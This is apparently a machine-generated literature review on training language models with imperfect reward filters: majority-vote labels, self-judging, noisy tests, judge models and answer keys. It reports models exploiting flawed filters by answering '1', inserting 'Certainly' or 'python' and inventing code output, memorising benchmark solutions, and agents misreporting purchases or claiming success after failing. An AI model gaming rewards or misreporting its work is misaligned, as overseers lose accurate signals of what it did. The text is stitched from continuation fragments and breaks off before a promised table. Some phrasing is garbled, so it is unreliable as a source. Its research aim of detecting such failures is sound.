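In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base answered "1" to nearly every problem after training on majority votes. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose true answer is 1, while its average reward rose by almost half.

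### Why wrong majorities spread

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a feedback loop within a single problem. When a wrong answer wins the vote, training makes that answer more likely, so its majority grows in the next vote. Right answers to the same problem receive no reward. The share of problems with a wrong majority also rises sharply with difficulty, which is consistent with the earlier collapse on DAPO.

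This process alone can't explain a collapse to one answer, because it wouldn't affect problems where the majority answer is right. The error also has to spread between problems. If "1" wins the vote on some hard problems, training may make the model slightly more likely to answer "1" on others. Eventually "1" wins votes that the right answer used to win.

Agreement among a model's answers is a poor sign of progress on its own. According to *From the Inside Out* (2026), when Qwen2.5-7B trained on problems from the 2024 AIME, this agreement rose much faster with majority votes than with true labels.

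Shafayat and colleagues also trained their model on those 2024 problems and tested it on the same ones. It settled on a single answer to nearly every problem, but accuracy stayed high. They suggest that a set of only 30 problems protects against collapse, because the votes soon become unanimous and the model has nothing more to learn. But *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a collapse on the 2025 AIME, which also has 30 problems. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was weaker, and nearly all of its majority answers were wrong from the start. During training, agreement rose towards 100% and accuracy fell to zero. In a separate test with another model, drawing 64 answers per problem instead of 16 made training steadier, as it should if the extra votes remove sampling noise, though they would not change which answer the model favours.

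### Ways to prevent the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was to stop training when accuracy peaked. The peak came at nearly the same step on every test set, so a validation set of 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, was enough to find a good stopping point. Stopping there preserves the gain but does not extend it, and it requires a small answer key.

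They also took all the votes from the original model before training and never updated them. Training was much more stable, and the model did about as well as with updated votes. Some of the labels were still wrong, but their error rate was fixed, as in an ordinary noisy answer key, and the model could no longer raise its reward by changing its own labels.

Their third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO. They chose these problems either by the original model's accuracy, which requires an answer key, or by the size of its majorities. Either way, the model kept improving through three passes and did about as well as when trained on all of DAPO with true labels. This is the most encouraging of the three results because selecting by majority size needs no labels. But that method depends on large majorities usually being right, and the experiment doesn't show whether the collapse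 would come later.

A later paper, *Don't Peek at the Answer*, still uses majority votes as rewards but does not train the model directly on the words of the final answer. A vote for "1" can then directly reinforce the reasoning that came before the answer, but not the "1" itself. Accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained with true labels.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards answers only when the vote is sharply concentrated on one. Weak majorities are especially harmful in GRPO because of how it scales rewards. If a share f of the answers agrees with the majority, each of those answers gets an adjusted reward of √((1 − f)/f). This is 2.65 when 4 of 32 answers agree and 0.38 when 28 agree, so each accepted answer gets about seven times as much reward from the less reliable vote. Skipping weak majorities avoids this problem, but a wrong answer with a large majority is still rewarded.

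To correct a wrong majority vote, the filter needs information from outside the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* checks answers with an external tool and gives more weight to those that pass, so a minority answer can win. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) covers other safeguards, including one that is triggered when right answers start to disappear from the vote. It cautions that the reward in these methods still depends on the model's own answers.

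*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have not settled when votes can replace an answer key. It examines whether the errors in a batch of rewards share a component. Errors that push the model in unrelated directions should largely cancel out, but a shared push, such as one towards the answer "1", builds up.

### Confidence in the reasoning

Like an answer key, a vote ignores how the model reached its answer. Jang and colleagues tried to correct this by asking the model whether its reasoning was correct and treating the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence in the reasoning. They combined this with the model's confidence in the answer and used DPO to train it to prefer its more confident solutions. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when each model writes one answer per question.

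| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B, votes | Llama-3.1-8B, confidence | Qwen2.5-7B, votes | Qwen2.5-7B, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.5 | +2.6 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple choice) | +1.5 | +3.0 | +1.9 | +3.1 |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | +1.3 | +3.1 | +3.7 | +6.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | +2.5 | +2.0 | +4.2 | +4.2 |

Confidence in the reasoning had its clearest advantage on the two multiple-choice benchmarks, where lucky guesses are most common. It did no better than voting on the hardest MATH problems, which have open-ended answers. Most of the differences are small, but they fit the pattern that lucky guesses would produce.

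Jang and colleagues also combined this measure with true labels on ARC-Challenge. Answer accuracy reached 88.3%, and 81.9% of solutions had correct reasoning, compared with 73.6% when the filter checked only the answer. So the model's confidence contained some information that the answer key did not. They note that an overconfident model could still reinforce its own bad reasoning, and they don't report whether their method delays the kind of collapse that Shafayat and colleagues found.

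### A model judging its own answers

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) used the model itself as the only filter. Their main task was a logic puzzle in which some people always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and then judged each solution 16 times. A solution counted as right if at least 60% of the verdicts were "correct", and as wrong if at least 60% were "incorrect". The researchers discarded the rest and trained the model with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions.

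They trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. They also tried thresholds from 50% to 80% and repeated the procedure with true labels in place of the model's verdicts.

| Model | Before | Self-judged, 60% threshold | Self-judged, best threshold | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.8% | 5.6% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
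| 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 53.6% |

The two larger models kept about 60% of the gain from true labels. The smallest gained almost nothing at its best threshold and got worse at the other three. Size is not the only factor, since Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 17.3% to 19.4%, while true labels raised it to 30.6%. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs to solve about 30% of these puzzles before its verdicts help more than they harm, which fits the results for all four models.

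The judges were inaccurate. The 4B model accepted 26 of 50 right solutions and 21 of 50 wrong ones, for a Youden index of 0.10. The 1B model accepted 16 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, for an index of 0.02. With so few solutions, neither index is clearly different from zero.

Training on pairs may explain how such a weak judge produced a gain of almost ten points. The model can learn about correctness only from pairs with one right and one wrong solution. If the judge's errors are random, the 4B model's acceptance rates imply that about 60% of those pairs favour the right solution. Over many pairs, the model can learn from that majority, much as a classifier can learn the right rule from labels that are only mostly right. For the 1B model the figure is about 52%, so the pairs favouring the wrong solution would nearly cancel out those favouring the right one.

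Repeating the verdicts helps only with random errors. In a separate test of the 4B model as a judge of these puzzles, its precision was 45–55% with a single verdict, depending on the prompt, and 50–55% with a majority of three. A higher threshold made the verdicts more accurate but left fewer pairs to train on. At a threshold of 80%, the 12B model did not improve.

Qi and colleagues also let the model revise its solutions after criticising them, and paired each solution the model rejected with the revision it accepted. This raised the 12B model to 52.8%, close to the 53.6% reached with true labels, and the 4B model to 42.2%. The 1B model did not improve. In a sample of 100 solutions, one revision by the 4B model corrected 27 wrong solutions and made 12 right ones wrong. For the 1B model, the two numbers were nearly equal.

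### Further rounds of self-judgement

The 4B model was much better at judging solutions after one round. It accepted 31 of 50 right solutions and 9 of 50 wrong ones, which raised its Youden index from 0.10 to 0.44. This is the reverse of the patterned example, yet the gains shrank. Accuracy was 40.7% after one round, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three.

Those figures are for the best threshold in each round, which a developer couldn't have identified without an answer key. In the third round, the other three thresholds gave scores between 40.4% and 42.6%, all below the second-round score, so for practical purposes the gain had stopped after two rounds.

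Coverage, the share of puzzles the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, rose only from 78.0% before training to 78.8% after three rounds. The model had become more consistent at giving solutions it could already find, but had hardly learned to solve new puzzles.

Gains were also smaller on ordinary mathematics. After training on 20,000 problems from a collection that includes proofs and open-ended science questions, the 4B model's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on a 500-problem sample of MATH but did not improve on GSM8K. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model cannot reliably detect plausible but flawed reasoning in such problems, though they could not separate this effect from that of the change in subject matter. Doubling the training data to 40,000 problems added little and slightly lowered accuracy on two of the benchmarks.

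True labels were much more useful after self-judged training than before it. In a two-round experiment, the 4B model trained first on puzzles with two or three people, then on puzzles with four or five.

| First round | Second round | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-judged | Self-judged | 44.8% |
| True labels | Self-judged | 48.0% |
| Self-judged | True labels | 53.3% |
| True labels | True labels | 53.3% |

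The self-judged rounds in the table use the best threshold. When the second round used true labels, the final accuracy was the same whether or not the first round had used them too. The errors in the first round apparently did no lasting harm, so a developer who can get true labels for only one round should probably use them in the last.

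## What reinforcement-learning experiments add

Online reinforcement learning uses the same kinds of filter as self-training, but it also makes rejected answers less likely, so its results only partly apply to self-training. The experiments are still useful because they run for hundreds of steps, while most offline experiments with injected errors stop after one round. The longer training gives the model time to learn mistakes that the filter accepts.

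### Random errors in programming

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests. The reward was the share of tests a program passed, with a small penalty for answers without a code block. With accurate tests, the average reward on 90 held-out problems rose from 0.487 to 0.890.

The researchers then reversed test results at random, turning passes into failures and vice versa. Reversing up to 20% of results lowered the final reward by less than 0.01 (1 point). The drop was 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 points at 30%, where the Youden index is 0.4. At 40%, the reward fell markedly.

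These figures are imprecise because each noise level had only three to six runs. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8 at 20% noise, and from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 2.7 at 5% noise. The results rule out a large loss at these levels, but they don't show that either level is safe.

Two features of the experiment also made the noise easier to tolerate. First, the penalty for a missing code block was never wrong, and early answers often ran out of space before they finished. Some of the 40-point gain therefore came from learning to finish answers and format them properly, which didn't depend on accurate tests. Second, the researchers drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so the errors could average out, unlike a misprint in an answer key, which is the same on every pass.

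### Whole groups and single answers

In the runs described so far, each random error reversed the test results for all of the model's answers to a problem. GRPO learns from differences between those results, so reversing them all pushes the model in exactly the opposite direction. If this happens with probability p, the average push is 1 − 2p times its normal strength. With p at 20%, it still points the right way, at 60% of normal strength.

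Plesner and colleagues also tried three other ways of reversing 10% of the results. The table gives the final average reward.

| What each error reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (accurate tests) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for all answers in a group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for all answers in a group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
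| One test's result for one answer | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors in single answers lowered Qwen3 8B's score by two to three points at a noise level where whole-group errors barely changed it. Most of these comparisons rest on only one or two runs, but the difference has a plausible explanation. With groups of eight programs, as in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, errors in single answers can disrupt a group in which every program is right. If each program's reward had a 10% chance of being reversed, this would happen 57% of the time. Reversing the whole group does no harm in that case because the eight rewards stay equal.

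The tolerance of 20% to 30% noise therefore applies to the milder kind of error. A judge model that marks answers one at a time probably makes errors closer to the more severe kind.

### Two judge models as filters

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a judge model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. They trained Qwen3 8B once with each of two judges and measured the results with the real tests.

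| Filter | Best reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3 30B judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3 4B judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |

With the smaller judge, the reward peaked at step 39 and then declined, while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. The model seems to have learned to exploit the judge's false positives. With only one run per judge, the experiment doesn't measure how much damage a given error rate does.

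### False positives and false negatives

In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied the two kinds of error separately. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The table gives averages over six benchmarks and three training runs.

| Injected error | Accuracy | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
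| None | 48.4% | 70.1% |
| 5% of right answers rejected | 48.2% | 69.8% |
| 10% of right answers rejected | 47.8% | 69.3% |
| 5% of wrong answers accepted | 47.6% | 68.9% |
| 10% of wrong answers accepted | 46.8% | 67.7% |

False positives at a 10% rate lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, and false negatives at the same rate lowered it by 0.6. Only the first drop is much larger than the variation between clean runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.46 points.

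False positives may have done more harm partly because there were more of them. When Fu and colleagues trained the same model with a variant of GRPO, about 29% of its answers were right in the first third of training and 45% in the last third. Wrong answers outnumbered right ones throughout, so accepting 10% of them created more errors than rejecting 10% of the right ones. Rad and colleagues' equation for GRPO also predicts that false positives do more harm while accuracy is below 50%.

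### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a filter errs, it may be possible to adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The first replaces the filter's verdict v, which is 1 or 0, with

(v − f) / (1 − f − n)

where f is the false-positive rate and n is the false-negative rate. The denominator is the Youden index. If f is 10% and n is 20%, an accepted answer earns 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. Right answers then earn 1 on average and wrong answers 0, as they would with a perfect filter. But as the index approaches zero, the adjusted rewards become very large and training becomes unstable.

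The second correction needs only the false-negative rate, n. It gives accepted answers a weight of n and rejected answers a weight of n − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The weights on right answers average zero, while those on wrong answers average −0.7. The model therefore improves by moving away from wrong answers.

Cai and colleagues tested the second correction on mathematics problems, using a rule-based checker that rejected some correct answers because of their format. They had a small judge model recheck a sample of the rejected answers to estimate the false-negative rate. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

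| Model | Before training | Checker only | Judge only | Checker, with judge's rechecks | Checker, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The judge on its own did worse than the checker for every model and left Llama less accurate than before training. Three of the four models also did worse when the judge could overturn the checker's rejections than with the checker alone, even though this should have reduced false negatives. The judge probably also accepted wrong answers. Using the judge's rechecks only to estimate an error rate gave the best average each time.

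Some of that improvement may not come from correcting errors. GRPO usually scales rewards within a group, which would cancel the first correction completely. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this step for both corrections, so the corrected and uncorrected runs also differ in how they scale rewards.

In another test, the false-negative rate depended on the format of the answer: 5% for some formats and 45% for others, such as decimals. The false-positive rate was 20% for all of them. Without a correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the two corrections, it reached 31.2% and 31.9%. The fall is hard to reconcile with the theory for random errors, because the Youden index was positive for every format (0.75 or 0.35). In the experiment by Rad and colleagues, a model still improved with an index of 0.3.

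### The dispute over wrong answer keys

Some researchers have claimed that reinforcement learning tolerates much higher error rates. Lv and colleagues (2025) reported little loss when up to 40% of rewards were reversed at random. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on labels that were supposedly all wrong, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a sample of competition problems, came within 5% of the accuracy achieved with clean labels.

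Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the labels that Shao and colleagues had used. These were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that an automatic checker had marked wrong. Eight of the 20 answers in the first sample were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and in other cases the checker had failed to match a right answer written in a different form from the key.

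Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and used a symbolic checker and GPT-5 to compare these with the supposedly wrong labels. They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems. In a final sample of 100, they found no errors in GPT-5's verdicts.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the remaining wrong labels was less accurate than the same model trained on clean ones, by 9.0% on MATH-500, 10.0% on AIME competition problems and 8.5% on AMC problems. (These appear to be percentage points.) The drop in accuracy grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were.

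When Zhu and Kang rewarded any answer that put its final result in a box, right or wrong, the model did as well as with the wrong labels or slightly better. This model can therefore improve without any information about which answers are right, which helps explain why earlier results looked so good. Compared with the box-only reward, all-wrong labels gave none of the gain that correct labels would have added. With a single attempt per problem, accuracy still rises above its starting level, as Shao and colleagues observed. With several attempts, though, the model trained on wrong labels solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained one.

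The claim by Lv and colleagues is about verdicts reversed at random, and Zhu and Kang object that rule-based filters don't err that way. When a problem's label is wrong, the filter rejects every right answer and accepts a particular wrong one. Its Youden index for that problem is therefore negative, and repeated passes don't average the error out.

The labels in this experiment were also mistakes the model was already prone to make. It earned about two and a half times as much reward on them as on clean labels. Its accuracy peaked around step 200 and then declined. Labels drawn at random from the integers 1 to 1,000 did even more damage, leaving accuracy 6.7% to 27.8% below the untrained model's. GRPO's scaling may be part of the reason. If one of 16 answers matches a random label, its scaled reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the average, so a rare chance match has a large effect.

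### Errors in a real dataset

Zhu and Kang also studied human errors in BIRD, a collection of questions about databases, each paired with an SQL query that should answer it. They checked 600 training examples and found that 372 (62%) needed correction. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected examples.

On a corrected test set, the models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on clean examples. This gap is smaller than a 62% error rate might suggest, perhaps because some faulty queries still return the right result or nearly so. The gap doesn't mean that the models got worse than they were before training.

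Zhu and Kang supplied Cai and colleagues' second correction with an estimate of the error rate, but it still did not consistently beat ordinary GRPO on mathematics with 50% wrong labels. Neither did four other modified training methods. The correction assumes that the filter rejects right answers at the same rate on every problem. With wrong labels, that rate is close to 100% on some problems and zero on others, and an average rate doesn't identify which problems are mislabeled.

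### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran the clearest test of systematic errors. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the right answer. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for up to 500 steps, each with 64 new problems and four answers per problem.

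The researchers started with an exact filter and added one kind of error at a time. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems.

| Filter | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
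| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call the three outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors mostly caused a delay, in which accuracy rose more slowly but ended fairly close to the clean result. OLMo lost more from false negatives than from false positives, the reverse of what Fu and colleagues found. It spent much of its training above 50% accuracy, where the GRPO equation predicts this reversal, but Qwen did not show the same pattern.

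Systematic false negatives also caused only a delay. When the filter rejected right answers that contained a common formula marker, the models stopped using the marker and kept improving. In an extreme version, the filter rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then learned the arithmetic. A model can adapt this way only if the filter accepts some right answers, so it can't learn a subject in which the filter rejects everything.

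Systematic false positives did lasting damage. Training plateaued with the near-miss filter and with "Certainly", and collapsed with "python". The pattern held in three repeated runs, with two other training methods, and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

Even the plateaus may overstate what the models learned. Before training, the Qwen model already scored 53.3% when its word choice was made less random, so part of its rise to between 64% and 69% may have come from more consistent answers rather than better arithmetic.

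### Why near misses and keywords had different effects

A near-miss filter, which accepts answers within 10% of the right value, still rewards useful behaviour at first, because getting that close usually requires mostly correct working. But by about step 50, the filter was accepting nearly every wrong answer. All four answers to a problem then earned the same reward, so the model could no longer learn from differences between them, and accuracy stopped rising.

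When the keyword was "Certainly", the model began its answer with that word and then worked through the problem much as before. It could earn the full reward without being right, but the word did not interfere with the arithmetic. When the keyword was "python", the model changed its whole way of answering. It wrote a short program and then made up the output, since it had no way to run the code. This produced wrong results, such as −33.054 instead of 79.637 for the sum above.

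To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a phrase. They score each answer with the exact filter, compare its score with those of the other answers to the same problem, and average the result over all answers that contain the phrase. A positive value means answers with the phrase tend to be better than the rest. They then trained OLMo with many three-word phrases as triggers, including these four.

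| Phrase that the filter always accepts | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases associated with good answers led to plateaus. Of the two phrases associated with bad answers, the more common one took over, and the model ended up repeating its instructions without solving anything. The rarer one disappeared as the model got better at arithmetic, and did almost no harm.

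### Why the starting error rate was a poor guide

In these experiments, the filter's error rates before training did not predict the outcome. The phrases "To the result" and "reason step by" each triggered the filter in about one answer in eight, yet one model levelled off at 68% accuracy and the other collapsed to 2%.

A filter that makes fewer mistakes at the start can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues cut the near-miss range in half, so that the filter accepted only answers that were slightly too high, or only answers that were slightly too low. Each half accepts fewer wrong answers than the full range, but both led to worse results, especially for OLMo. One explanation is that a model that aims for the exact value will sometimes miss on the wrong side and lose its reward, so it is safer to aim slightly toward the side the filter accepts.

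The effect of a filter's errors also depends on the starting model. A version of Qwen2.5 already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the flaw that had made the other models collapse had no effect on it. But the near-miss filter, which had previously caused only plateaus, made this model collapse at most thresholds.

### Which results carry over to offline filtering

Reinforcement learning's high tolerance for random errors probably doesn't fully carry over to offline filtering. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and the filter misclassifies 20% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Of 100 answers, it accepts 24 right ones and 14 wrong ones, for a precision of 63%. If the gain from fine-tuning is proportional to precision, as in the programming experiments of Zhou and colleagues, these errors remove more than a third of it. With reinforcement learning, Plesner and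 colleagues lost less than one point out of 40 at the same noise level. In reinforcement learning, penalties for rejected wrong answers offset much of the reward that other wrong answers receive by mistake, while offline filtering applies no penalties.

Cai and colleagues' second correction depends even more directly on those penalties, because nearly all of its effect comes from negative weights on rejected answers. The damage from random labels also seems specific to reinforcement learning. An offline filter with random labels would accept almost nothing, so it would mainly cause a shortage of training data. False negatives also did almost no harm offline in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

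The results on systematic false positives are more likely to carry over to self-training, because they depend on what the filter accepts. Suppose 13% of a model's answers contain a trigger and are all wrong, while a fifth of the rest are right. Out of 100 answers, a filter that accepts every right answer and every answer with the trigger keeps about 17 right ones and 13 wrong ones. If the model learns to copy this set exactly, 43% of its answers will contain the trigger.

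How far the trigger spreads in later rounds depends on how much the model's other answers improve. If they all become correct, the filter accepts everything and the trigger's share of answers stays at 43%. If only one in five is still correct, the share reaches 79% after two rounds and 95% after three. Real training usually raises accuracy by much less than perfect copying would, so the trigger could spread quickly. However, "let me verify" disappeared, which shows that not every mistake the filter accepts will spread.

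A small difference in acceptance rates can prevent permanent collapse. When Egashira and colleagues made the filter accept "python" answers only 80% of the time, accuracy rose slowly and no longer collapsed for good. When the filter accepted them 50% of the time, training was close to normal. The odds model predicts an effect in the same direction offline. An independent second check that catches even some of the mistakes could therefore be more useful than its average accuracy suggests.

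Using an exact filter at every tenth step was also enough to lift the models off their plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse took one at every second step. Offline, a developer could check the answers by hand in some rounds, but this would help only while the model still produces right answers to select. After the "python" collapse, Qwen solved only 4% of problems within 16 attempts, so even a perfect filter would have had little to keep. The developer would have had to go back to an earlier model.

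## Task-completion signals: tests, checkers and judge models

Most of the experiments so far used mathematics problems or short programs, where the filter checks a single answer. Developers also train agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. For agents, the filter checks whether a whole run completed its task. It might run tests, apply a coded rule to the final state of a website or database, or have a judge model read the record of the run. If the filter accepts a run, every step usually goes into the training data, including mistaken ones.

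### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues (mostly bug reports) from open-source Python projects. A model receives an issue and the project's code, then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests determine whether the patch passes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated whether the projects' maintainers would accept such patches (METR, 2026).

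METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. Five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written the patches for 95 issues. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch, and mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some of their rejections reflect differences of opinion. To adjust, METR also divides each acceptance rate by 68%.

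The table converts METR's averages into approximate error rates. It assumes that the tests never reject a patch the maintainers would accept.

| | Unadjusted | Adjusted for human patches |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that pass the tests | 56% | 56% |
| Patches that maintainers would accept | 21% | 32% |
| Precision of the tests | 37% | 57% |
| False-positive rate of the tests | 44% | 35% |

These rates depend on treating a maintainer's approval as the standard. Some rejected patches fixed the issue but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests don't check. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the issue. Style probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When METR counted a patch as good if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, scores were still about half the test-based scores.

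Errors were more common in some projects than in others. The adjusted gap between the tests and the maintainers was 18 percentage points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, so a developer who trained on passing patches from all three would get much cleaner data from scikit-learn than from pytest.

METR found few false negatives. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. But METR did not choose these patches at random, and with only 27 issues the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

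### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI looked for false negatives where they were most likely. The audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

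- 35.5% had tests that require a particular way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests import a function by a name that the issue never mentions, so many valid patches fail.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the description leaves out. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a patch that fixed three.
- 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and the 59.4% it found faulty make up 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16%. Both percentages count faulty problems rather than wrong verdicts, so neither is the false-negative rate for the whole benchmark. A model can write a bad patch for a problem whose tests are also bad, and rejecting that patch is correct. This may partly explain why METR found so few valid patches among the rejected ones.

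OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automated check of the tasks, the tests and models' failed attempts flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers found 249 (34.1%).

The engineers chose overly lenient tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The true share could be higher, because lenient tests produce few failures for an automated check to detect, and nobody reviewed the tasks it did not flag.

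The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so these models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark, or more than a quarter of all the broken tasks. On those tasks, either the tests were too lenient or the model produced details that the description did not ask for.

Memorisation is one way a model could know those details. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their original human solutions. A test that demands one particular solution can therefore reject a correct new patch and accept a memorised one, so using it to filter training data would favour recall over problem-solving.

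### Rules and judges for web agents

Web tasks rarely come with a test suite. Their benchmarks usually apply a coded rule to the agent's answer or to the final state of the website. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared these rules and 12 judge models with the verdicts of six experts, who labelled 1,302 runs by agents built on four models. The runs covered 351 tasks from five benchmarks. When two experts labelled the same runs, they agreed on success 89.3% of the time.

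The first two columns of figures in the table are from the study. The other two are estimates that assume 30% of runs succeed.

| Filter | Precision | Right runs accepted | Wrong runs accepted | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 5% | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 15% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 64.3% | 89.8% | 21% | 0.68 |
| NNetNav judge | 52.5% | 82.4% | 32% | 0.50 |

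The rules have the highest precision, but the GPT-4o judge has a better Youden index because it accepts far more of the successful runs. The rules look like the better filter when a developer fine-tunes on accepted runs and can collect more of them, because precision matters most in that case. In online reinforcement learning, the Youden index matters more, at least for random errors, and that favours the judge.

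Many of the rules' false negatives came from small differences in wording. One task is to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepts "Acadia National Park" but rejects a full sentence with the same answer. Such errors can also reverse the ranking of two models. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL had a higher success rate than GPT-4o under the rules (29.5% against 25.6%) but a lower one under the experts' labels (33.3% against 42.3%).

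The judges' false positives often came from accepting the agent's own account of what it had done. In one run, the agent opened an item in the first row of a page but reported opening the one in the second row, and the judge accepted the report. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the shopping cart, but the judge reported a purchase.

More recent judges seem to be stricter. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) also uses *AgentRewardBench*'s labels, and reports that several language models had a precision of 77–89% but accepted only 35–65% of successful runs. These models received a shortened text version of the page and no screenshots, so they may have missed some evidence of success. Kev-4B, a smaller model that gives only probabilities, accepted 88% of successful runs with a precision of 65.3%. Raising its acceptance threshold would probably increase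 its precision but make it accept fewer successful runs.

Checks that read an application's internal state can mark runs more accurately than a judge model that relies on the screen. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both methods with human annotators on 120 computer tasks. The coded checks agreed with the humans on 113 tasks, and the judge model agreed with them on 95. The judge had access to only part of the evidence in programs such as Blender, where success may depend on files or logs that are not on the screen. But someone has to write the checks for each application, while a judge can mark a new task straight away.

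### When an agent says it has finished

The easiest completion signal to obtain is the agent's own claim of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often agents make this claim after failing. Its main data are 9,876 customer-service runs from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The runs come from tau2-bench, a benchmark that checks the final state of a simulated database.

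If the filter accepted every run in which the agent claims success, its false-positive rate would be the share of failed runs in which the agent makes that claim. The last column assumes that the agent claims success in every successful run.

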